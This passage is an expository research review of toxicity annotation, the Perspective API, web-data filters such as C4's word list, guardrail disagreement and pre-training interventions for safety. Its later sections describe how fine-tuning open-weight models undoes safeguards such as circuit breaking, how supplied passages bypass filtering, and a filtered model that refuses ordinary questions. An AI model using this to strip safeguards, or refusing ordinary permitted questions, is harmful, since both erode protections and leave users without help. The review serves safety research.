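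Groups with similar totals can still disagree about particular comments. For about 12% of the comments, the African American group's average differed from the control group's by at least one point on the four-point scale, and the figure for the LGBTQ group was almost the same. The differences went in both directions about equally often. Some must be due to chance, since an average of five ratings is imprecise. But 71% of the comments with large differences mentioned one of the identities, compared with about 49% of those with no difference, and chance alone would not produce that gap.

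Whether people judge a comment toxic varies with their experience as well as their identity. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people and found that those who had been harassed were more likely to call a randomly chosen comment toxic, as were young adults and people who identified as LGBTQ+. A developer who recruits annotators only by race or gender would overlook the effect of harassment.

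### Four ways to use ten ratings

Suppose ten annotators rate a post, and three of them belong to the group it is about. Those three call it toxic, perhaps because they recognise a coded insult. The other seven see nothing wrong. A majority vote labels the post "not toxic", and the classifier is trained to label similar language the same way.

The developer could instead keep the distribution and use 0.3 as the label. A common training method then penalises the model for predicting a probability p by

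−0.3 log p − 0.7 log(1 − p),

which is smallest when p = 0.3. The model learns to report that about three readers in ten would object, so a moderator can see that the post is contested. But with a cut-off of 0.7 the post stays up, just as it would after a majority vote. The number also doesn't distinguish this post from one that annoyed three people who have nothing in common.

A third option is to model each annotator. Davani and colleagues built a network that shares most of its parts across annotators but predicts each person's answer separately, and it performed better on subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech. For a similar new post, the model might predict three objections, all from the same group, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give them.

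Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes that decision explicit. Whoever uses the classifier chooses the make-up of a jury, and the software predicts how people with those characteristics would vote. If the targeted group has a share q of the seats, and proportions a of its members and b of everyone else call the post toxic, the expected share of votes for "toxic" is

qa + (1 − q)b.

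In the example a = 1 and b = 0, so the result depends entirely on how many seats the group gets.

| Method | Result from the same ten ratings | Decision at a cut-off of one half |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | "Not toxic" | Post stays up |
| Distribution | 0.3 | Post stays up |
| Each annotator modelled, both groups weighted equally | 0.5 | Tie |
| Jury of 12 with 2 seats for the targeted group | 2 votes to 10 | Post stays up |
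| Jury of 12 with 7 seats for the targeted group | 7 votes to 5 | Post comes down |

Real groups are rarely so united. If 70% of the targeted group and 20% of other people found the post toxic, the group would need more than 60% of the seats to get it removed. Jury learning can't determine the right number of seats, but it does require someone to choose a number. With a majority vote, the number depends on who happened to sign up for the work.

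The example also has three annotators from the targeted group, which is more than most posts would get. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports that most projects use only three to five raters per item. African Americans make up about 13% of the US population, so if a developer picked five Americans at random for each post, about half of the posts would have no African American rater.

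### Disagreement about chatbot safety

DICES, a dataset that Aroyo and colleagues built at Google, has far more ratings per item. Its smaller part contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. All 123 raters, recruited in the United States and roughly balanced by race and age, rated every conversation. For each one, they answered 16 questions on topics such as dangerous content, bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" marked it as unsafe. The larger part has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in India and the United States.

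The company's own safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and their label differed from the raters' majority vote in 34% of cases. The experts chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe" for 30% of the conversations, while the reverse happened for 4%. Using the majority vote would have produced a much more lenient dataset than using the experts' labels. Some of the difference may come from the experts' better knowledge of the company's rules, since they write the guidelines for raters and the questions covered rules such as a ban on promoting brands, as well as harm. The disagreement therefore does not prove that the raters missed real dangers.

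Raters within each racial group disagreed with one another. Latino and Latina raters agreed most among themselves on one measure, and White raters did on two others.

### Construct validity

A measure has construct validity if it captures the concept it is named after. The hospital algorithm lacked it because it used spending to measure how much care people needed. Jacobs and Wallach brought the idea from the social sciences into research on algorithmic fairness in 2021. In 2025, Wallach and colleagues argued that evaluations of generative AI also need to be checked for construct validity, because developers claim to measure contested concepts in their systems.

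Hartmann and colleagues apply these ideas to Perspective. Under this approach, researchers first turn a broad concept, such as harmful speech, into an explicit definition, called a construct. They then build an instrument to measure it, and each step needs its own evidence. Perspective's instrument includes the instructions, the annotators and the model.

Jigsaw's definition is open to dispute because it assumes that toxic comments drive people away. In an experiment that Hartmann and colleagues cite, removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, so some readers evidently stay for it. This does not refute the definition, since scrolling through a feed differs from taking part in a discussion, and the target of an insult may leave while onlookers stay. The main difficulty with the definition, as the experiment shows, is that the annotator has to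 guess who will leave.

Perspective also misses much of what makes a comment toxic. It scores a text without information about who wrote it, to whom or in reply to what, and it uses only the first 501 characters. Context can make a comment seem more or less toxic. In *A Study Towards Contextual Understanding of Toxicity in Online Conversations*, annotators judged more samples toxic when they could see the context, while the workers who knew a tweet's dialect judged fewer tweets offensive.

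Validity also depends on how people use the score. Researchers have used it to measure hate speech and political incivility, which overlap with toxicity but differ from it. In one test against human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress, Perspective's best F1 score was 0.33 out of 1. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of uncivil tweets that the tool catches. Toxicity benchmarks would not have revealed this problem. Many use labels from the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training data, so a high score on them mostly shows that the model learned the scheme.

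Similar doubts extend beyond toxicity. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Several interviewees, including some with a technical background, thought common tests fail to capture what harm to people means. One called the habit of putting everything on a scale from 0 to 100 "totally arbitrary".

### The case for a single label

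Some disagreement among raters is error. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Keeping their ratings for the sake of diversity would only have added noise. Error is harder to identify among the remaining raters. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023) distinguishes disagreement caused by different opinions from disagreement caused by an ambiguous comment or instruction. Clearer instructions can reduce the second kind, but the two can't be told apart from the ratings alone. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate sincere disagreement from error.

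Consistency also matters, because people who comment on a news site should be able to find out the rules and expect moderators to treat similar comments alike. If the site bans personal insults, annotators are there to apply that rule, and their own approval of insults is not a useful second perspective. Disagreement among annotators matters much more when a researcher asks for their own opinions.

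The evidence on identity also weakens the idea that a few members of a group can represent it. Black and White raters gave posts in African American English similar ratings, and the rater groups in Goyal and colleagues' study differed in both directions. Keeping the full distribution of ratings would also preserve prejudice, because raters with racist beliefs tended to see less racism in anti-Black posts, and their ratings would count as much as anyone else's.

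These are good arguments for enforcing a single rule, but not for letting a majority of annotators write it. A site can publish one definition, settled with the people it is meant to protect, and have trained annotators apply it. Developers can also store individual ratings, as DICES does, even if they train on a single label. This takes few resources and lets others check later whether the label consistently differed from one group's ratings. Perspective's users could not run this check on its training data, because Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were.

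### Replacing Perspective with language models

In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw explains that AI has advanced and demand for a separate toxicity tool has fallen. It offers no direct help with moving to another service. On a support forum for Discourse, which makes software for online communities, users suggested switching to general language models.

Language models give a site's operator more control over the definition of toxicity. With a guardrail such as Llama Guard, the operator writes a policy in ordinary language, and the model applies it. A forum for Black users could state that certain words are acceptable among its members, which it could not do with Perspective's fixed definition. But Hartmann and colleagues point out that this moves the choice of definition to whoever writes the policy, and that operators seldom keep a proper record of changes. They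 argue that anyone who uses a language model to label toxicity should publish the instructions and settings.

Using a language model as the annotator doesn't remove the problem of aggregation either. Asking one model the same question ten times measures how consistent its answers are, not how much ten people would disagree. A developer can instruct the model to answer as a member of a particular group, but would need ratings from real members to check how well it does so.

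It is unclear how much of the bias against African American English remains in Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues still listed it among the model's faults in 2026, but the studies they cite date from 2019 and 2021, and Jigsaw has since retrained the model without publishing a record of the changes. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A more lenient model probably flags fewer harmless posts in every dialect, but the gap between dialects could remain. This bias may also outlast Perspective. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data, and its documentation warns of bias against vulnerable minorities.

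Before the shutdown, Hartmann and colleagues saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to study the final version's errors on those texts, but they will be unable to test new sentences after December. Hartmann and colleagues also asked Jigsaw to release the models and the annotation guidelines. Without information about the annotators and their instructions, outsiders can measure the bias against African American English but cannot tell whether it came from the annotators, the instructions or the choice of comments.

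## Word lists and classifiers that clean web text before pre-training

Developers use toxicity labels to moderate comments and to train classifiers that select which web pages a language model will learn from. Authors may notice and complain if a moderator wrongly hides their comment, but they have no way to find out if a pre-training filter wrongly removes their page.

Raw web text needs cleaning. Much of the text used to train language models comes from Common Crawl, the archive also used to build LAION-5B, and most of what Common Crawl collects is gibberish, menus, error messages or duplicates. People disagree about the further step of removing pages because they are offensive.

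### Three kinds of filter

Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, describe a filter as a score and a rule for acting on it. If v(x) measures how undesirable a document x is, the filter keeps the document when

v(x) < t,

where t is a cut-off that the developer chooses. The common kinds of filter differ in how they calculate the score.

An address filter checks which website a page comes from. According to *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024), Meta used a blacklist of addresses for its Llama 3 model. Such a filter can remove whole pornographic sites with little computation, but it does little about abuse on an ordinary forum.

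A word-list filter checks a page's text for banned words. The developer has to decide whether one match is enough to remove the page.

A classifier learns from labelled examples and then scores new text. Dolma, an open collection of training text, was filtered with a small classifier trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments. A classifier can in principle tell a slur from a discussion of the slur, but it also learns its annotators' mistakes, including any bias against African American English.

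Some developers also use classifiers to measure "quality". For GPT-3, OpenAI trained one to recognise text that resembled Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit, and removed pages that were too different. Choosing these reference texts means judging whose writing is good. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan et al., 2022) treats that judgement as a matter of language ideology.

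### How a page gets into C4

The best-documented word-list filter is the one used to create the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4. Google researchers built C4 from Common Crawl's April 2019 archive and described their filtering rules in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). They trained their T5 model on C4, and other developers used it for models such as Gopher and Chinchilla.

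Suppose a clinic publishes a page of advice on contraception. The C4 filter first drops every line that has fewer than three words or does not end in a punctuation mark, which removes the menu and headings. It also drops a line about turning on Javascript. The page passes the next tests because it has at least five sentences, no placeholder text and no curly brackets, which usually indicate computer code, and a language detector assigns at least a 99% probability that it is in English. But the page contains the word "sex" once, which is on the list of banned words, so the filter removes the whole page. The word list would not exclude a page that insults a minority in polite vocabulary.

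Because one match is enough, long pages are at greater risk. If a fraction e of ordinary words are on the list and they occur independently, a page of n words survives with probability

(1 − e)^n.

If an average of one word in 10,000 is on the list, a 400-word page has a 96% chance of passing the filter, a 5,000-word report has a 61% chance, and a 50,000-word book has less than a 1% chance.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) counted 395 million documents in C4 without the word list and 365 million with it. The list removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, because the removed documents were on average more than three times as long as the others. Some of that difference in length may come from the kinds of page removed, such as long erotic stories.

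### Who wrote the list

The list came from Shutterstock, a stock photo company whose staff wanted to keep bad words out of their site's search suggestions and recommendations. In the notes to *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), they admit that its contents are subjective and vary between cultures. They chose words by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" They also invited anyone to add words, and the project has lists for 28 languages.

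This was a sensible test for search suggestions. A photo site loses almost nothing by not suggesting the word "sex", because customers can still type it. But blocking the word in training data removes every page that contains it.

The Google researchers used the list to clean their data and did not claim that it defined harm. They grouped offensive language with placeholder text and source code as material "unlikely to be helpful for any of the tasks we consider", which included translation and answering questions. Another company had made the list for a different purpose, so nobody involved had decided which text would hurt people if a language model learned from it.

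Similar lists remained in use. *Fietje* (2024) describes a Dutch model released that year, whose developer removed any document containing a listed term. The list included "zak" and "uilskuiken", insults that also have harmless meanings. The developer accepted the loss of some harmless documents to keep the data clean, and planned to add other methods later.

### What the C4 list removed

Dodge and colleagues examined 100,000 of the documents that the list had removed, grouping them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law or politics.

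The filter was more likely to remove mentions of sexual orientation than of any other identity the researchers checked. They read 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these discussed same-sex marriage or relationships. In this small sample, most of the removed documents were the kind of material the filter was meant to catch.

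Dodge and colleagues used a program that estimates dialect from vocabulary and found that the list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but 6.2% in White-aligned English. One reason is that the list bans a word that many Black speakers use among themselves without meaning it as an insult. The researchers advised developers to stop using word lists to filter web text.

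They also predicted that models trained on the remaining text would work poorly for the groups concerned, which would be a quality-of-service harm, but they did not test this by training models with and without the list. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, provide related evidence. They found that techniques for making a language model's output less toxic also made the model worse at continuing text that was in African American English or mentioned minority identities. They traced the problem to toxicity datasets in which harmless features of such text happen to occur alongside toxic labels. A filter trained on the same datasets could also treat those features as toxic, but the study measured the effects of detoxifying models, not of filtering web pages.

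### African American English in later collections

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for African American English, which they call African American Language, in 12 open collections of training text and found that it was rare in all of them. The same dialect program found it in 0.07% of C4's documents, and in 0.11% when the researchers left out the word list. Across the collections, the share ranged from 0.0009%, in one restricted to educational text, to 0.18%, in one that was lightly filtered.

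The list therefore removed more than a third of the documents that the program identified, but there were so few of them that the dialect would have been rare in C4 even without the list.

The researchers also asked three native speakers with training in linguistics to read 1,054 of the texts from C4. Their answers cast doubt on the dialect program. The readers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts it rated 50 to 60% likely to be in the dialect, but in only 23% of those it rated over 90% likely. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The 42% removal rate that Dodge and colleagues reported rests on the same program, so it covers a good deal of spam as well as people's own writing, and the rate for people's own writing could be higher or lower.

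Even texts with features of the dialect were often poor examples of it. The readers thought 51% of those in C4 were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to be written by a human, and others were posts in which companies imitated the dialect to sell something. About 12% of the documents that the program identified in C4 shared a run of at least eight tokens (words or parts of words) with hip hop lyrics. A model that learns the dialect from such sources may learn a caricature, and filtering out fewer pages could make this representational harm worse.

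The word list partly achieved what its users wanted. Texts that the three readers considered inappropriate for a model to produce, or likely to reinforce stereotypes, were less common in the filtered version but still made up 28.9% and 24.5% of its texts, respectively. These figures are shaky because the readers barely agreed on what was inappropriate and agreed no more than chance would predict on what was a stereotype.

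Deas and colleagues then ran 16 newer filters, which used classifiers or other models, on equal numbers of texts in African American English and White Mainstream English. Thirteen filters gave the texts in African American English lower average scores, which made those texts more likely to be removed. Two of the three exceptions judged quality partly by resemblance to Wikipedia, which is surprising because such filters reward formal writing.

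This test used texts whose dialect the program had identified with at least 80% confidence, the range in which the native speakers had found the fewest real examples in C4. Some of the gap may therefore come from filters reasonably rejecting search terms and spam. A second test avoided this problem by using recorded interviews, tweets and song lyrics from known sources. Eleven of the 16 filters favored the interviews over both other sources. But that test had no White Mainstream English texts for comparison, so it cannot show whether the filters treated the dialects equally.

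### Named people and seven filters

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers had become less open about how they removed harmful text. The reports on ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention a method. Google's report on Gemma stated only that the company had used rules and classifiers to remove "harmful or low-quality content". Outsiders can therefore test the published filters but can't tell which ones the leading companies use now.

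The researchers ran seven filters on samples from Common Crawl. They searched the samples for mentions of people with Wikipedia pages and grouped those people by gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" category also includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
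|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase list of slurs | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check, a classifier | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

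The word lists and toxicity classifiers removed at least as large a share of mentions of women as of men of the same origin, and the Shutterstock list removed nearly twice as large a share. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that such filters systematically increase the underrepresentation of women. They are right about the direction, but the effect is small. By the figures in the table, the Shutterstock list reduced women's share of mentions from about 21.5% to about 21.2%, so most of the imbalance was already on the web. The real effect could be larger, because the test removed single sentences, whereas C4's filter removes whole pages.

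It matters which women the removed text describes. Among Western women, the filters most often removed text about pornographic actors, although that was not one of the five most common occupations. As Stranisci and Hardmeier acknowledge, removing such text is not necessarily bad. The percentages don't show whether the filters also removed ordinary reporting about these women, which would be a greater concern.

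The comparison also shows that the filters differed in what they flagged as harmful. The Shutterstock list mostly matched sexual words, while the Hatebase list matched words about race and women, including "slave" and "blacks". Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier labelled harmful. A quality filter is a poor substitute for a word list or classifier that targets harmful text. The Wikipedia filter removed 15% of all sentences but only about 10% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful, so harmful sentences made up a slightly larger share of the remaining text.

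### Filters and guardrails on the same sentences

A page that passes a filter may be judged in a similar way later, when a guardrail checks a chatbot's prompts and answers. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters and three guardrails on sentences from about 100,000 Common Crawl documents. The filters were the Shutterstock and Hatebase word lists, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse.

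They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of sentences on which two systems give the same verdict, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Correcting for chance matters because most sentences are harmless. Suppose two systems each flag 10% of sentences at random. They will both pass 81% and both flag 1%, so they will agree on 82% by chance. If two systems with the same flag rates agree on 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

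Each guardrail has its own categories of harm. The table lists the most common categories among sentences that a guardrail classified as unsafe but none of the four filters flagged.

| Guardrail | Source of its categories | Most common categories | Kappa with the Shutterstock list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 14 categories from Meta's usage policy | Intellectual property 35%, privacy 34% | 0.249 |
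| MD-Judge | 66 categories from SALAD-Bench, a safety test | Representation and toxicity 75%, socioeconomic harms 12% | 0.498 |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | Alibaba's own multilingual list | Illegal acts without violence 24%, sensitive political topics 23%, sexual content 20% | 0.504 |

MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.604. Meta's Llama Guard had a kappa of only 0.340 with MD-Judge and 0.301 with Qwen3Guard. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard each agreed more closely with a photo company's list of sexual words than with Llama Guard. All three guardrails agreed only weakly with the other filters. A developer who picks a guardrail is therefore choosing a definition of harm, even if no one on the team has compared the categories.

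Stranisci and colleagues go too far in concluding that the filters miss harm that guardrails catch, such as breaches of privacy. Developers build guardrails to check conversations, but the study gave them isolated sentences from the web as if a user had typed each one. The study's own annotators rejected most of the guardrails' labels, so those labels are weak evidence that the filters missed anything.

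### Which groups the systems flagged

Four of the seven systems flagged sentences mentioning transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as sentences mentioning cisgender (non-transgender) people.

| System | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |
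| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| Hatebase list | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The same four systems flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. The other three did not treat transgender people worse, so the paper's conclusion that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups is too broad.

The researchers calculated these percentages only for sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so the figure for the Shutterstock list does not mean that it flags three-quarters of all sentences about transgender people. This method can also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose the word list flags 10 of 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, and the other filters flag 10 different sentences about the first group and none about the second. The list's rate would be 50% (10 out of 20) for the first group and 100% (10 out of 10)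 for the second, even though it treated both groups identically.

Sentences about transgender people were more often in the set because of a sexual word, and two of the guardrails tend to flag the same sentences as the sexual word list. Those guardrails' higher rates for sentences about transgender people may therefore partly repeat the list's result instead of confirming it independently. The rates also don't distinguish pornographic advertisements from news reports. If pornographic sites account for many of the web's mentions of transgender people, even an accurate filter would flag those mentions more often. To show bias, the researchers would need to compare flag rates for harmless sentences about each group, drawn from the whole web sample.

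Mentions of Central America had the most extreme rates. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of them, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama Guard 95.9%, while Dolma's classifier flagged 8.1%. Rates this close to 100% might come from a few websites that repeat nearly the same text. The margins of error would not reveal this, because they are calculated as if each sentence were independent. Someone would need to check the underlying pages before treating the result as prejudice against the region.

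All these figures are based on whom a text mentions, so they do not measure whose writing the filters remove. A hostile article about transgender people would count, but a transgender author's page about gardening would not.

### What human readers would have kept

Two linguistics students on an internship, a man and a woman, read 500 of the sentences. They decided whether to remove each one and could describe the harms of keeping it and of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged.

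Dolma's classifier flagged an example describing how people scrape rough skin to examine a wart, but one student wanted to keep it because removing it would deprive people of health information. The most common reasons for keeping a sentence were practical information (76 cases) and political viewpoints (54). The students' reasons for removal included sexualised commodification (cited 41 times) and hate speech or discrimination (14).

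The high percentages do not mean that a filter gets nine in ten decisions wrong, because the researchers deliberately chose many of the hardest sentences, those on which the systems disagreed. The students agreed with each other on 85% of sentences, but their kappa was only 0.46. If both removed sentences at about the same rate, these figures imply that each removed only about one in six. They were reluctant to remove anything, perhaps partly because the instructions asked them to weigh the downsides of removal.

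Their reasons also conflict. They wanted to remove some advertisements for sexual services because these objectify sex workers, and to keep others because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. The second reason is weak when an agency may have written the advertisement. Sex workers might have had a firmer opinion, but the researchers did not ask them. Stranisci and colleagues describe the annotation as a first pass and plan to recruit a more diverse group. They also recommend consulting members of affected groups about how training data represents them.

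### The case for filtering

None of these studies trained a model on its filtered text. They measure what filters remove, and removing a page does not in itself harm the people it mentions. Much of what the C4 list removed was pornography or abuse. A developer might reasonably give up some good pages to avoid training a model on that material, especially when billions of other pages remain. Losing good pages matters more for a dialect or subject with few pages.

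Guardrails cannot always replace filtering. Arnett and colleagues argue that safety has to start with the training data, because once a developer releases a model for anyone to download, it can no longer place a check between the model and its users. Albalak and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering made a model's output less toxic but the model worse at recognising toxic text, a trade-off that later research has studied in detail.

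Word lists are appealing largely because a computer can check trillions of words against them quickly, an advantage even critics acknowledge. *Negative words can be harmful*, a post on a researcher's blog, argues that word lists are fundamentally flawed because toxicity depends on context, but it recommends replacing the Shutterstock list with a newer one rather than abandoning lists.

### Better filters

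Some of these faults are easy to fix. For the ROOTS corpus, BigScience researchers removed pages with a high proportion of words typical of pornographic spam. That rule would keep the clinic's page, which uses "sex" only once, and would be no more likely to remove a long document than a short one.

A filter also works better when its makers know the text. Arnett and colleagues wanted to train models on old books and newspapers, many from the 18th and 19th centuries. An existing toxicity classifier treated capital letters and words such as "army" as signs of toxicity. In one newspaper collection, a word that many lists include as an insult to women always referred to female dogs or other animals. The researchers built their own classifier, Celadon, which scores text from 0 to 3 on violence and on four kinds of discrimination. They plan to keep mildly toxic texts with a warning and have a language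 model rewrite the worst ones, so that they lose less of the limited supply of text.

However, they have little evidence that the labels are sound. Llama 3.1 labelled two million samples for the project, and the researchers tuned its instructions against only 15 human-labelled passages. The model was also very sensitive to any description of violence, which is a drawback for a collection with so many historical texts. Rewriting old texts would also misrepresent the past to a model trained on them, because people would appear to have expressed fewer prejudices than they did.

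Developers could also measure a filter's effect on different groups before using it. Dolma's developers tested their toxicity classifier on several English dialects, which Stranisci and Hardmeier describe as a notable exception. Stranisci and colleagues want every word list to come with figures on how often it flags text about each group. The figures would be more useful if they counted harmless text separately, because otherwise a developer could improve them by leaving more abusive text in the data.

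Filters can only select from text that is already on the web. Most of the filters that Deas and colleagues tested favoured natural conversation in African American English, but transcripts of it are scarce online, and they think the choice of sources may matter more than the filters. They recommend that speakers of the dialect help choose those sources, and warn that collecting more conversations without the speakers' consent could expose private information. They also cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in White Mainstream English, so these speakers might tell a developer that a model should understand the dialect without imitating it.

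## Changing pre-training data to make models safer

Researchers test how filtering affects a model's behaviour by training several models from scratch in the same way and varying only the data, since the effect cannot be predicted from the number of pages removed. Large differences in behaviour must then come from the data, but small ones may be due to chance because two training runs never turn out quite alike. These experiments are expensive, so most use models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which are much smaller than the models behind leading chatbots.

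The experiments also bear on whether developers should change what a model learns in pre-training or correct the finished model afterwards. Correcting it afterwards is cheaper, and easier to redo if people change their minds about what counts as harm, so changing pre-training is worthwhile only if it works noticeably better.

### The cost of filtering toxic text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. For some models, they removed documents that the Perspective API scored as toxic, using cut-offs from a lenient 0.95 to a strict 0.3. The filtered models produced less toxic text, but they were also worse at recognising toxic text and at answering questions in most subjects, even after every model had extra training on each task.

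By contrast, models trained on text filtered for "quality", meaning text that resembled Wikipedia and books, did better on the tests but produced more toxic text. Longpre and colleagues also found that removing the least toxic documents helped with some tasks, and they concluded that no single filter suits every purpose. A company that wants a model to moderate comments, for instance, has good reason to keep abusive text in the training data.

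### Removing facts about dangerous biology

Toxic language turns up all over the web, whereas facts that could help someone misuse biology are concentrated in far fewer documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing those documents would lastingly prevent a model from knowing these facts. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model and undo a safeguard by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small collection of text.

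The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text. To build their filter, they used a language model to extract technical terms from scientific documents on the subject. The strict version of the filter removed any document with at least two of these terms, which was about 8% of the pre-training documents. In a milder version, a classifier checked some of the flagged documents and put harmless ones back. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

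To measure what the models knew, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test written by subject experts. Its questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge related to dangerous topics. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer without seeing the question. They also made a harder version in which the model judged each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. Filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

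At this point, filtering worked about as well as circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better on the harder version.

Filtering withstood fine-tuning better than circuit breaking did. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the parameters) of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not weaken the effect of filtering.

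O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone equipped to run a hundred can probably run thousands. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding good text to train on. The original WMDP project, which covered biology and other subjects, cost more than $200,000.

When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could still use it about as well as an unfiltered model. Circuit breaking reduced this weakness, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood both fine-tuning and supplied passages. Filtering may therefore achieve less in a chatbot that can search the web, although a user could also search without the chatbot.

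### Filtering word by word

Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents keeps the rest of a document when only one passage is a problem. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping knowledge of biology. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, they replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

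The researchers trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, and both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models. The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. A model trained with whole documents removed did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. Both filtered models scored near chance on medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced knowledge of biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

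Filtering a subject out of pre-training data can create a new risk, because the model may still answer questions about that subject. When asked about dry lips, one model trained without medical text replied fluently that they could be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. Someone who did not know about the filtering might believe it. A filter for dangerous biology could similarly mislead a student or laboratory technician with an innocent question, unless the model also learns to decline.

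Rathi and Radford therefore trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with placeholders refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones, even though one might expect a model to need some knowledge of a subject to recognise it. The model trained with whole documents removed did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

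The proposed explanation is that the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Consistent with this, filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar. A developer could not easily get such a model to answer questions about one and refuse questions about the other.

Document filtering also performed less well in the study than in *Deep Ignorance*. Undoing token filtering with placeholders took 13 times as much text as undoing a leading post-training method, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much. The two results do not contradict each other, because the studies differed in subject, model size and post-training method. They suggest that the size of filtering's advantage over post-training depends heavily on how developers filter.

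### Adding toxic text on purpose

One experiment found that adding toxic text to the pre-training data could lead to a less toxic model. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 1 billion parameters on C4, the filtered web collection, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points.

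Their explanation starts from the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in a space of internal numbers. When a model has more concepts than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so some overlap. Li and colleagues call this entanglement and measure it for a concept i as

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j,

where each v is a direction with length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept is separate from all others, and 1 means that it shares a direction with another.

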